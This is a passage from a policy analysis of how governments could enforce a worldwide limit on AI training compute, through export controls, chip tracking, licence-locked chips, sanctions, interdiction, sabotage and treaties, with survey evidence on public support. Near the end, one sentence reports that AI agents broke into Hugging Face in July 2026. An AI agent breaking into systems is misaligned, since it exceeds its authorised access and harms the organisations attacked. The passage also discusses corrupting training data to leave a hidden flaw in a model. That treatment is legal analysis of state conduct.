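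The limit equals the peak speed of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of that peak, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 39 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. The rule is probably the closest any government has come to restricting computing power worldwide, and the United States did not need a vote in Congress or the agreement of the host countries. But the rule depends on who the customer is, so an American company could rent the same chips for a training run of any size.

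The United States cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent, so it uses future chip supplies as leverage. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already serving restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future shipments.

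The Act would do much less to enforce a general compute limit. It does not restrict training inside the United States. It controls items, so the department regulated rented computing power only indirectly, through the chips that provide it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the department license the rental itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The 2018 Act also controls Americans' activities abroad only for a short list of purposes, such as nuclear explosives, missiles and foreign military or intelligence services. Unless Congress added AI training to that list, an American engineer could probably help a civilian company overseas exceed a compute limit.

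The department can also loosen its controls, as it did when it let Nvidia sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that a House committee approved 42 to 2, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. The President could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to stop a sale he wanted.

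Allied governments control exports of chipmaking equipment under their own laws. The Netherlands licenses exports of advanced chipmaking machines under a national rule that the EU's regulation on dual-use goods permits, and Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in 2023. If the Dutch government dropped its rule, the US government would still have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. The Match Act, another bill before Congress, would press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of such equipment in China, according to The Standard.

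None of these governments needs the UN's permission. World trade rules generally forbid export bans but make an exception for security. China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the organisation to judge.

Governments can build much of a chip registry from export conditions. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt but must report monthly. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. In the US, a House committee has passed the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The act would require a way to verify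 the location of exported chips, and would require manufacturers to report suspected diversion.

The technology for locating chips is fairly close to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method in which a chip answers coded messages from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. In December 2026 Nvidia said it would require certain foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. A registry based on export law would still not cover most chips in the United States or any that China makes for its own use. Each government would have to pass a law to register the chips in its own country.

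### Why hidden chips require the most intrusive powers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored buildings, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They assess only whether each task is technically feasible, but the tasks also need very different legal powers.

Enforcement is easiest when the chips are already monitored. The host government has agreed to inspections, the owner has declared the building, and inspectors can watch the machines. If the inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator can cut power to the whole site from a single point. A statute can make the declaration, the monitoring and the power cut-off conditions of the owner's licence.

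To track new chips, governments need power over a small number of companies. One government can regulate some of these companies even outside its borders. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the November rule, manufacturers anywhere in the world now need an American licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the United States has not approved the chips' designer. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Taiwan and South Korea could do this under their own laws, but it would badly damage their economies.

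When authorities search for hidden chips, they don't know in advance whose rights they need to override. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months. It uses about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers, so an agency that wanted to find it from electricity records would have to search those of a great many customers who had done nothing wrong.

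Satellite observation needs no permission, but the satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed all four sites below 10 megawatts in its sample. Aircraft can capture more detail. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, but in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it required a warrant to aim a thermal camera at a home. A warehouse has less protection than a home against observation from outside.

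Informants may reveal more than sensors and intrude less on everyone else. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would not reward someone who reported an illegal training run on lawfully bought chips, so a compute statute would need its own whistleblower reward.

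If the authorities tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones mainly at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million existing chips might remain unaccounted for. Investigators may therefore need their broadest search powers for only the first few years, but they might need them for longer if the limit fell or smugglers got around the tracking.

Inspecting another government's hidden site is harder still. The Security Council can order a state to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq in 1991. Iraq obstructed them for years and ended cooperation in 1998. The order gave inspectors a legal right to enter, but in practice they needed Iraq's cooperation or someone willing to use force.

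### Chips that need several governments' keys

Licence-locked chips could let other governments stop an unauthorised training run without entering the country. Each chip would count down from a set number of operations. At zero, it would stop or become very slow until its owner obtained a new licence.

The locks would rely on digital signatures. A key holder signs each licence with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature against a matching public key that the manufacturer has built in. The chip also generates a random number that the new licence must contain, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one design in which thousands of these locks would control essential parts of the same chip, so that breaking one would achieve little. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1% of the area of an H100.

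With a multi-party lock, several governments would each hold a key. If a chip needs signatures from *k* of *n* key holders, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a renewal by refusing to sign. If the United States and China both had to sign, either could stop the chips. With five key holders and three required signatures, it would take three refusals. Requiring more signatures protects against reckless training, but also makes it easier for one government to use the chips as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

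The host country would consent once, when it allowed the chips to be installed. After that, a government could stop the chips by not signing the next licence, without passing a resolution, obtaining a warrant or sending inspectors. By contrast, sanctions require someone to act after a violation, and a veto or a slow legislature can prevent that.

A refusal would take effect sooner if each licence covered fewer operations. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about a month and require 10²¹ operations from each chip. To prevent an unauthorised run of that size, the key holders would have to grant each chip fewer than 10²¹ operations at a time. They would also need inspectors or other checks, because they could not tell from a count of operations whether a chip was training a new model or answering customers' questions.

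Multi-party control of off-switches does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as speculative because nobody has built a prototype or settled how to manage the keys and what happens if a government fails to respond. The off-switches also still need research and development, though some components are ready. The H100 can already check that its firmware carries a valid signature, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later. The paper cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the locks. Older chips would remain in use in the meantime.

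Governments may also refuse to buy chips with such locks. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches. Giving China a key would partly address its objection, but Chinese officials would still have to trust a chip designed by an American company. The United States could probably require locks on exported chips through licence conditions, but would need a new statute for chips sold at home. If it exempted domestic chips, other countries would be giving Washington control over their data centres without getting similar control over American ones.

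### Sanctions with and without the Council

Financial sanctions can freeze a company's assets and stop banks from dealing with it. If the Security Council ordered them against a developer, the developer could not simply move its money to a neutral country. However, China and the United States could veto sanctions against their own developers.

The United States can act alone under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have any interest. Most modern American sanctions programmes rest on this statute, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026).

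IEEPA binds Americans, people in the United States and American companies, including their foreign branches. Brookings' *IEEPA and its limits* notes that sanctions are not directly enforceable against American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The law influences other foreigners mainly because they need dollars. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A bank that risked a similar penalty would probably drop an AI developer under American sanctions, even if the bank's own government had not approved the sanctions.

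IEEPA would be much less useful against an American developer. The government might point to the company's foreign investors, but it would also have to show a threat that came substantially from abroad. The statute also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to stop President Trump from banning TikTok downloads. A developer might argue that a finished model also qualifies, although the exemption excludes some export-controlled material.

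President Trump also used IEEPA for tariffs. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The majority said the statute does allow the President to take other actions, such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions, but declined to define the full extent of his power over imports.

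A President could therefore still use IEEPA to freeze the assets of a foreign company that broke a compute limit, or to ban imports from a country that sheltered it, but not to put a 10% tariff on that country's goods. As the government pointed out in its defence, it is odd that he could impose a ban but not a milder tariff. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of power because it raises revenue. Other statutes authorise tariffs, but with conditions. For example, the Commerce Department must investigate imports and report on them before the President can impose tariffs on national security grounds.

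The ruling has limited bearing on unusual sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for government actions of great economic or political importance. That part of the opinion is not binding precedent, but a future court could still apply the doctrine if a President used IEEPA to restrict AI training in a way no President had tried before.

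American sanctions can continue after Security Council sanctions end or are vetoed. Congress can end the national emergency they depend on only by passing a law, which the President can veto. In *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress had never tried to end such an emergency before 2023. If IEEPA lapsed, the UN Participation Act would still let the President apply sanctions that the Council had ordered.

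### Stopping a shipment

On the high seas, a ship is under the almost exclusive authority of its flag state, the country where it is registered. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship may board a foreign ship without the flag state's consent only on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading. Carrying smuggled chips or missiles is not one of them. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the *So San*, a stateless ship taking North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. A warship may board a stateless ship, but the United States released the missiles because it had no legal ground to seize them.

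The Bush administration responded in 2003 with the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). More than 100 states have since endorsed it, but China has not. Members promise to search their own ships when they have good reason to suspect a cargo related to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to seriously consider letting other members board those ships. The PSI is not a treaty and creates no new legal powers.

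The United States made the arrangement more useful by signing boarding agreements with 11 flag states, including Liberia and Panama, where many of the world's ship owners register their ships. Under the 2004 agreement with Liberia, American officials may board a suspect ship if Liberia has not answered their request within two hours. Liberia consents in advance but can still refuse a particular request. These agreements cover weapons of mass destruction and related materials, so the governments would have to extend them to cover chips.

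A UN Security Council resolution can remove the need for consent. In 2016 the Council let states inspect ships off Libya for illegal weapons without the flag state's consent, as long as they first made good-faith efforts to get it. In 2017 it still required the flag state's consent for North Korea-related searches on the high seas, but if the flag state refused, it had to send the ship to a port for inspection.

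Interdiction at sea would probably catch few chips, because they are valuable and light enough to fly. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so two large cargo planes could carry 10,000 H100s. Nobody can safely board a plane in flight, so the chips would have to be stopped at the airports where the planes land. Customs officers there can use domestic law without relying on the PSI. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, after the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

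### Sabotage and strikes

Cyber sabotage that disables a foreign training facility breaches the host state's sovereignty by the standards of most states that have published a view. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) divides governments into three camps. One, which includes France and the African Union, holds that any unauthorised access to computer systems on another state's territory is a violation. Another, which includes most Western states and like-minded ones such as Japan, requires physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government functions. Kurosaki discusses theft and the corruption of training data rather than the destruction of data centres, but switching off a facility would appear to meet either test.

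The United Kingdom and the United States, which both have powerful cyber agencies, dissent. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies on the ban on intervention, which requires coercion. Sabotage meant to force a government to abandon its AI programme might count as coercion. The United States accepts that a cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances", but has avoided saying whether sovereignty is an independent rule. Kurosaki points out that these positions give both countries weak legal grounds to object if a rival steals or corrupts their AI models.

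An attack that corrupted the training data would be harder to classify, because the finished model could be useless or contain a hidden flaw while the data centre continued to work normally. Kurosaki notes that states could disagree about whether this counts as a loss of function, and that the damage might go unnoticed for months. An attack that physically destroyed chips could count as a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), written by legal experts, classifies Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force.

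A compute treaty could make some sabotage lawful. When one state breaks an obligation, an injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, to bring the violator back into compliance. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. If China had promised to stay below a compute threshold and exceeded it, another member could argue that locking the operators out for a month was a lawful countermeasure. Destroying the chips would be much harder to defend. Members could not use this argument against a country that had never joined the treaty, because that country would not have broken a treaty obligation.

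In the United States, the President can approve covert sabotage in a written finding and report it to Congress's intelligence committees. A 2018 law also affirms that the military may conduct clandestine cyber operations. Neither route requires a vote, and voters or allies cannot easily withdraw support from an operation they do not know about.

Military strikes formally require the strongest authority, but the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026 without authorisation from the UN Security Council or Congress. The Protective Actions in the MIRI draft would at most add the consent of the states that had joined. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to end hostilities within 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves them, but an air campaign could destroy a data centre on its first night.

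## Whose approval changes what publics and governments accept

A government can use force without approval from the Security Council or its own legislature, as the United States did against Iran, but voters, allies and companies may then be less willing to help it. Political scientists have tested how much it matters whether the Council, a legislature or allied states approve, mostly by asking people about wars.

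### The Security Council and American opinion

An American president's approval rating often rises when the country enters a conflict, which political scientists call a rally. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter, 2004) analysed the rallies in every militarised dispute that involved the United States between 1945 and 2001. Rallies were up to 9 points larger when the Security Council supported the use of force, even after controlling for other differences between the disputes.

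The Council may just have supported conflicts Americans would have liked anyway. But *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020) describes a later study in which Chapman found that rallies in public support grew most when the endorsement came from Council members that usually voted differently from the United States. That fits Thompson's view that approval is more informative when it comes from governments with different interests.

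The effect may not extend far beyond the United States. *Rally 'Round the Union Jack* (Lai and Reiter, 2005) studied Britain from 1948 to 2001 and found a rally during the Falklands War, but no extra public support when Britain had international backing. Rallies are also unreliable. *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys* (Seo and Horiuchi, 2022) found that leaders generally lose support when they enter a militarised dispute.

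Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers show randomly chosen groups versions of a story that differ in one detail, so a difference in support must come from that detail or from chance. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, reports that joint backing from the Security Council and NATO raised support in that experiment by about 24 to 27 percentage points. The effect came mainly from people who valued the institutions and people who lacked confidence in the president.

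The experiment presented the Council and NATO together, so it could not show which of them people were responding to. Chu separated the two in his own surveys. He had Americans read a news article about their government's plan to intervene in a massacre of civilians abroad. In a representative sample of 1,000 people, support was 26.4 points higher when NATO alone approved than when NATO and the Council both opposed the plan. Adding the Council's approval raised support by only 4.3 more points, which could be due to chance. In a second survey, of 408 people, NATO's approval added 15.7 points on average and the Council's added 6.

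Polls on real interventions show a similar pattern. Chu found that 57% of Americans supported intervention in Bosnia, which both NATO and the Council backed, and 53% supported the Kosovo campaign, which only NATO backed. Only 33% supported striking Syria in 2013, when neither had approved.

Chu argues that Americans see NATO as a club of fellow democracies and care about their country's standing in it. Legal authority seems to matter much less to them. Given a list of bodies, fewer than a quarter of his respondents could identify the UN Security Council as the only one that can authorise force under international law. Telling people that the law required the Council's approval lowered their support for an intervention if NATO also opposed it, but NATO's approval largely removed this effect.

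Grieco, Matsumura and Tago found a smaller difference between NATO and the Council. In December 2017 they asked 2,017 Americans about a safe zone in Syria that would need 20,000 troops. Approval from either institution raised support, and neither raised it significantly more than the other or than both together. The respondents were paid online volunteers. The NATO version also promised troops, so some respondents may have been swayed more by the help than by the approval.

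In the 2011 study, distrust of the president made people more receptive to a second opinion. In the 2017 experiment, however, more than half of the respondents had no confidence at all in President Trump, and none of the endorsements changed their views significantly. The endorsements had the most effect on people who had some confidence in him or not very much. A president whom half the country deeply distrusts may therefore gain little at home from taking a compute limit to the Council.

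### Vetoes, allies and foreign publics

A foreign public might care more about the Council than Americans do, because it has less reason to trust the United States. *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (Tago 2015) describes experiments that Tago and Maki Ikeda ran in Japan. One used a scenario in which a dictator in an oil-rich Middle Eastern country orders mass killings and the United States asks the Council to authorise force. Respondents then rated their support for the American operation on a four-point scale.

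Support was about the same whether the Council approved unanimously, approved with abstentions, or failed to approve because Russia or China vetoed the resolution. It was lower when the United States withdrew its resolution. Tago concludes that people give a government credit for making the effort. He also found that a coalition of friendly states did little to raise Japanese support, which suggests that having many partners is a poor substitute for a UN vote.

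Chu reads the result on vetoes differently. He suggests that Japanese respondents cared whether democracies such as Britain and France supported the United States, and discounted objections from Russia and China. In his analysis of 7,852 respondents to his own Japanese surveys, the Council's approval alone raised support by about 7 points, and NATO's alone raised it by about 16. Japan is a democracy that works closely with NATO but is not a member.

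On either reading, the United States could lose a Security Council vote on a compute measure and still gain support in allied countries for having sought approval. The same vote might persuade nobody in China. If voters elsewhere discount China's objections, their own governments can more easily discount them too.

Chu also surveyed 1,839 Egyptians about an American intervention. Approval from the Council or NATO had no clear effect on their support, but the Arab League's approval raised it by almost 6 points. Different publics evidently listen to different institutions, so an enforcer would probably need several endorsements. For example, African governments might persuade African voters more effectively by acting through the African Union than by citing an agreement between the United States and China.

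### Approval and criticism from Congress

Most of the American research on legislatures examines what happens when a president acts without them. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner 2017) reports five experiments in nationally representative surveys. One concerned President Obama's Clean Power Plan, under which the Environmental Protection Agency would limit carbon dioxide emissions. Some respondents read objections from members of Congress, who said that the plan would raise energy prices and eliminate jobs, and that a change this large needed new legislation.

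These objections significantly reduced support for the plan, and Democratic critics were as effective as Republican ones, according to a summary the two researchers wrote for the American Journal of Political Science. Congressional opposition also reduced support for Obama's air strikes on the Islamic State and his cap on student loan payments. But respondents had heard active criticism, so the experiments do not show that they would have objected if Congress had simply not voted.

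Other studies disagree about whether people object to the lack of a legislative vote in itself. *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2018) found in three national survey experiments that people react badly when a president achieves a policy through his own powers instead of Congress. The reaction was strongest among people who agreed with his goals. But *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) found that Americans judge unilateral action mainly by whether they like the policy and the party behind it.

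Congressional authorisation seems to have a fairly small effect on whether Americans think military force is justified. Anderson and Reiss (2018), in *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 1*, asked about 1,000 American internet users when the United States would be justified in using force against another state. If that state had attempted a military strike, 47.2% said force was justified when Congress had authorised it, 4.3 points more than when Congress had not. The difference was 8.2 points if the state had only taken steps towards a strike. About three-quarters of the people who saw the survey declined to take it, so the exact percentages may not represent the country.

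These effects are smaller than most of those for international approval, but the studies used different questions, years and policies, so it does not follow that Congress matters less than the Council. Experiments that vary the approval of both would test this better, but they seem to be rare. Chu's surveys vary only the approval of international bodies.

Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran*, surveyed 1,018 American adults from 27 February to 1 March 2026, just as the second American campaign against Iran began. They asked whether the president needed various kinds of approval before using force to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities.

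| Whose approval | Necessary | Preferable but not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | 56% | 26% |
| Allies in the Middle East | 41% | 42% |
| Allies in Europe | 39% | 41% |
| UN Security Council | 38% | 37% |

Americans clearly put more weight on approval from Congress than from the Council. Florida State University's *Americans’ views on military force mixed* (2026) reports another survey that found even more support for congressional approval. Roughly 70% say presidents should obtain it before military action. Questions without an option like "preferable but not necessary" tend to produce higher support.

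But people who say a vote is necessary may still accept a strike without one. Smeltz and colleagues found that support for air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities was 49% among people who answered before the attack and 50% among those who answered afterwards. Far more Democrats (79%) than Republicans (34%) thought congressional approval was necessary, though some of those Democrats would probably care less about a vote under a Democratic president.

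### Whether governments respond to approval

Politicians and officials appear to care more about international approval than voters do. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, by Busby and colleagues, ran the same experiment on American foreign policy elites and the public, and found that the elites responded more to such approval. In 2023, Chu had YouGov ask 103 British members of parliament whether they preferred a humanitarian intervention approved only by NATO or one approved only by the Council. Some 47% chose NATO's and 21% the Council's. Many of these politicians would therefore accept an intervention that lacked the Council's legal authority if their allies supported it.

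Public opinion also influences politicians directly. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) reports an experiment in which learning what voters wanted changed Israeli legislators' willingness to use force. Approval that persuades a foreign public can therefore help persuade its government too.

Governments' contributions are better evidence than politicians' answers to pollsters. The wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 are the most obvious comparison. In 1991 the United States had a Security Council mandate, and its allies paid about $54 billion of the war's estimated $61 billion cost. Japan, whose constitution kept it from fighting, promised $13 billion towards the war and aid to the region. In Pacific Forum's *A view from Tokyo* (2026), a former Japanese diplomat credits the Council's resolution with helping the United States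 win support.

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without a UN mandate and paid nearly all of the cost. Turkey had let American aircraft bomb Iraq from its bases in 1991, but in March 2003 its parliament refused to let about 62,000 American troops cross its territory. That July India declined to send soldiers to help occupy Iraq, but said it could consider sending them if there were an explicit UN mandate.

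The wars differed in more than the mandate. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, which gave other governments a reason to fight regardless of what the Council decided. The United States also forgave about $7 billion of Egypt's military debt, and Egypt sent one of the larger contingents. The political scientist Marina Henke argues in *Constructing Allied Cooperation* (2019) that the country organising a coalition often recruits members through diplomatic ties, payments and pressure. By that account, a Council resolution gives governments a respectable reason to join, but many also want something in return.

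Sanctions are closer to what a compute limit would require, and American pressure has sometimes worked there without the Council. In May 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, India's foreign minister said India followed only UN sanctions. A year later the United States ended India's exemption from US sanctions, and India stopped buying Iranian oil. A government that says it will enforce only UN limits on chips might also give way if its data centres needed American supplies. But it would have little reason to search for hidden chips or share what it knew.

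Governments that win international approval may overestimate how much it impresses their citizens. In *The Elite–Citizen Gap in International Organization Legitimacy* (2022), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte, Jonas Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared surveys of the public and of elites in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. The elites were politicians, officials and leaders in business, the media, research and civil society. Overall, they had more confidence than ordinary citizens in each of the six organisations studied, including the UN. The Philippines was the only country without this gap.

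The four researchers trace much of the gap to differences in social position, political values, trust in domestic institutions and how strongly people identify with the wider world. If they are right, publicising a treaty body's fair procedures would probably do little to close the gap. The diplomats and researchers who draft compute treaties belong to the group that trusts such bodies most, so they are poorly placed to guess how voters would react to one.

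### Public opinion on limiting AI

In polls about AI itself, large majorities want stricter rules. Advocacy groups paid for several of these polls, including those with the most direct questions about a ban.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology after enough testing, and treaty negotiators would have to choose between those positions.

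In January 2025 YouGov surveyed about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a campaign group whose founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote one of the draft compute treaties. In the survey, 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% supported a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release.

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a foundation that generally wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The foundation's interests differ from those of the two campaign groups, so it is reassuring that its poll also found strong support for rules. But data security is a familiar worry,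 and a respondent could want better protection of personal data without wanting any cap on training.

A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 76% of respondents wanted international laws on AI and 69% wanted regulation by national governments. Many evidently wanted both, which would suit a treaty that each country implements through its own laws.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, while 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. The MIRI draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge of enforcement, although neither had the trust of a majority in the median country.

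These surveys all came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Opinion may have hardened since, and people may now find it easier to imagine what a limit is supposed to prevent.

None of the results above measures support for coercion. Someone who wants to outlaw superintelligence may still oppose inspectors in local data centres, sanctions on a friendly country or a strike on a hostile one. The Iran survey by Smeltz and colleagues shows that support for a goal can be much wider than support for using force to achieve it. Only 19% of Americans thought the United States should accept a nuclear-armed Iran. To stop Iran from enriching uranium, 79% supported diplomacy and 75% tighter sanctions, but only 49% supported air strikes on its nuclear facilities and about 40% supported sending troops to destroy them.

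Naming a real target also reduced support. In 2025, 72% of Americans said they would support using troops to stop another country from obtaining nuclear weapons, far more than supported sending troops to Iran a few months later. Polls about consequences for an unnamed country that breaks an AI treaty would probably exaggerate support in the same way.

Public support for using force over a training run would probably be even lower. Anderson and Reiss found that only 7.9% of their respondents would justify force against a state that had merely improved its ability to strike, even with approval from Congress. A government that finishes a powerful model has arguably done no more than that. To win support, an enforcer would need to convince people that the danger was close, and evidence of this might persuade more of them than a vote in any institution.

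### From wars to companies, and from Americans to the Chinese

The Clean Power Plan experiment is probably a better guide to the start of a compute limit than any of the war experiments. The plan restricted companies to prevent a diffuse future harm, and its critics talked about prices and jobs, as critics of a compute limit would. The result suggests a President who imposed a cap by executive order would lose support once members of Congress attacked the order. A vote in Congress would remove the constitutional objection, although opponents could still complain about the cost.

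None of these experiments included AI companies. A developer deciding whether to obey a cap will think mostly about fines, investors and whether its competitors are obeying. Public approval would influence it indirectly, by making it harder to lobby for repeal or to hire researchers for a prohibited run. Those researchers are a small and unusual group, so a survey of a thousand ordinary adults is very weak evidence of whether they would report their employer.

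The experiments on war could also overstate how much international approval would help a cap. Respondents usually read about soldiers killing civilians, which makes the purpose of an intervention easy to accept. The enforcer of a compute limit would have to explain why an ordinary-looking building was dangerous. But people know less about training compute than about war, so they might rely more on institutions they trust.

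The evidence for China is even thinner. The experiments above surveyed Americans, Japanese and Egyptians, and Chu expects public opinion to affect foreign policy less in autocracies than in democracies. Chinese citizens would mostly hear about a compute limit through Party-controlled media, so the leadership could present the same inspection as an honourable agreement or a foreign humiliation. UN approval could help a Chinese leader who already wanted a deal, because Beijing has long insisted that the UN should have the central role in governing AI. Approval from Congress or NATO would not help, and might make the deal harder to defend in China.

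## How long authorisations last

Nobody knows how long it will take to make more powerful AI safe, so a compute limit might have to last for decades. Approval in Washington or Beijing would be worth much less if the next leader could withdraw it.

The United States is a useful case because it makes international agreements in several ways. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while a congressional-executive agreement needs only a majority in each chamber. Congress often approves congressional-executive agreements in advance.

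### Whether treaties outlive other agreements

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long the two kinds of agreement last. He counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list of agreements that bind the United States, using the lists for 1982 to 2012. He then used survival analysis to estimate the chance that an agreement still in force would end in the coming year. This method can also include agreements that were still in force when the study period ended.

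Treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop off the list in any given year. The difference remained after Nyarko controlled for other factors, such as who was president. He concludes that a treaty signals a more serious commitment to the other country.

But presidents choose between a treaty and an executive agreement, and they may go to the Senate mainly with commitments they expect to last anyway. The United States usually uses treaties for extradition and double taxation, where governments need agreements indefinitely, and executive agreements for many short projects. Researchers can control for an agreement's subject, but much less easily for how firmly Democrats and Republicans supported it from the start.

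The political scientist Koremenos (2019), who studies treaty design, questioned whether an agreement that lasts a long time shows a serious commitment. An agreement to build a weather station might end because the station is finished, without anyone having broken a promise.

In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine asks why presidents use treaties when they have a substitute that is easier to obtain. One reason is that the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs nearly always include senators from both parties, so a new president inherits a commitment that some of his own party voted for. If that is why treaties last, a Senate vote on a compute limit would mostly reveal support for the limit rather than create it. Winning the last few votes with unrelated favours probably wouldn't make the limit last much longer.

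### Who can end a commitment

The US Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, with the one year's notice it required. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him for acting without a vote. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. Four justices thought the dispute was political and not for courts to decide, and a fifth thought it was premature because Congress had not formally opposed the President.

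No Supreme Court majority has decided who has the power to withdraw the United States from a treaty, so in practice the President has it. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, both without a vote in Congress.

In December 2023 Congress forbade the President to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could protect a compute treaty in the same way, but no court has tested the NATO law. In 2020 the Trump administration ignored a statute that required it to notify Congress 120 days before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty on reconnaissance flights, arguing that Congress could not restrict the President in this way.

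A domestic ban on large training runs would be harder to undo, because a President cannot repeal a statute. But he can decline to enforce one. In January 2025, three days after the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He extended that instruction several times.

British ministers can usually leave a treaty without asking Parliament, but they cannot change domestic law that way. In *Miller* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled by 8 to 3 that ministers needed an act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the European Union. A 1972 act had made EU rules part of British law, so leaving would remove rights that people could enforce in British courts. Parliament passed the necessary act within two months.

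If Parliament wrote a compute threshold into an ordinary statute, ministers could probably withdraw from the treaty without a vote in Parliament, and the statute would stay in force. They would be more likely to need a vote if Parliament had let an international body's thresholds take effect in Britain automatically.

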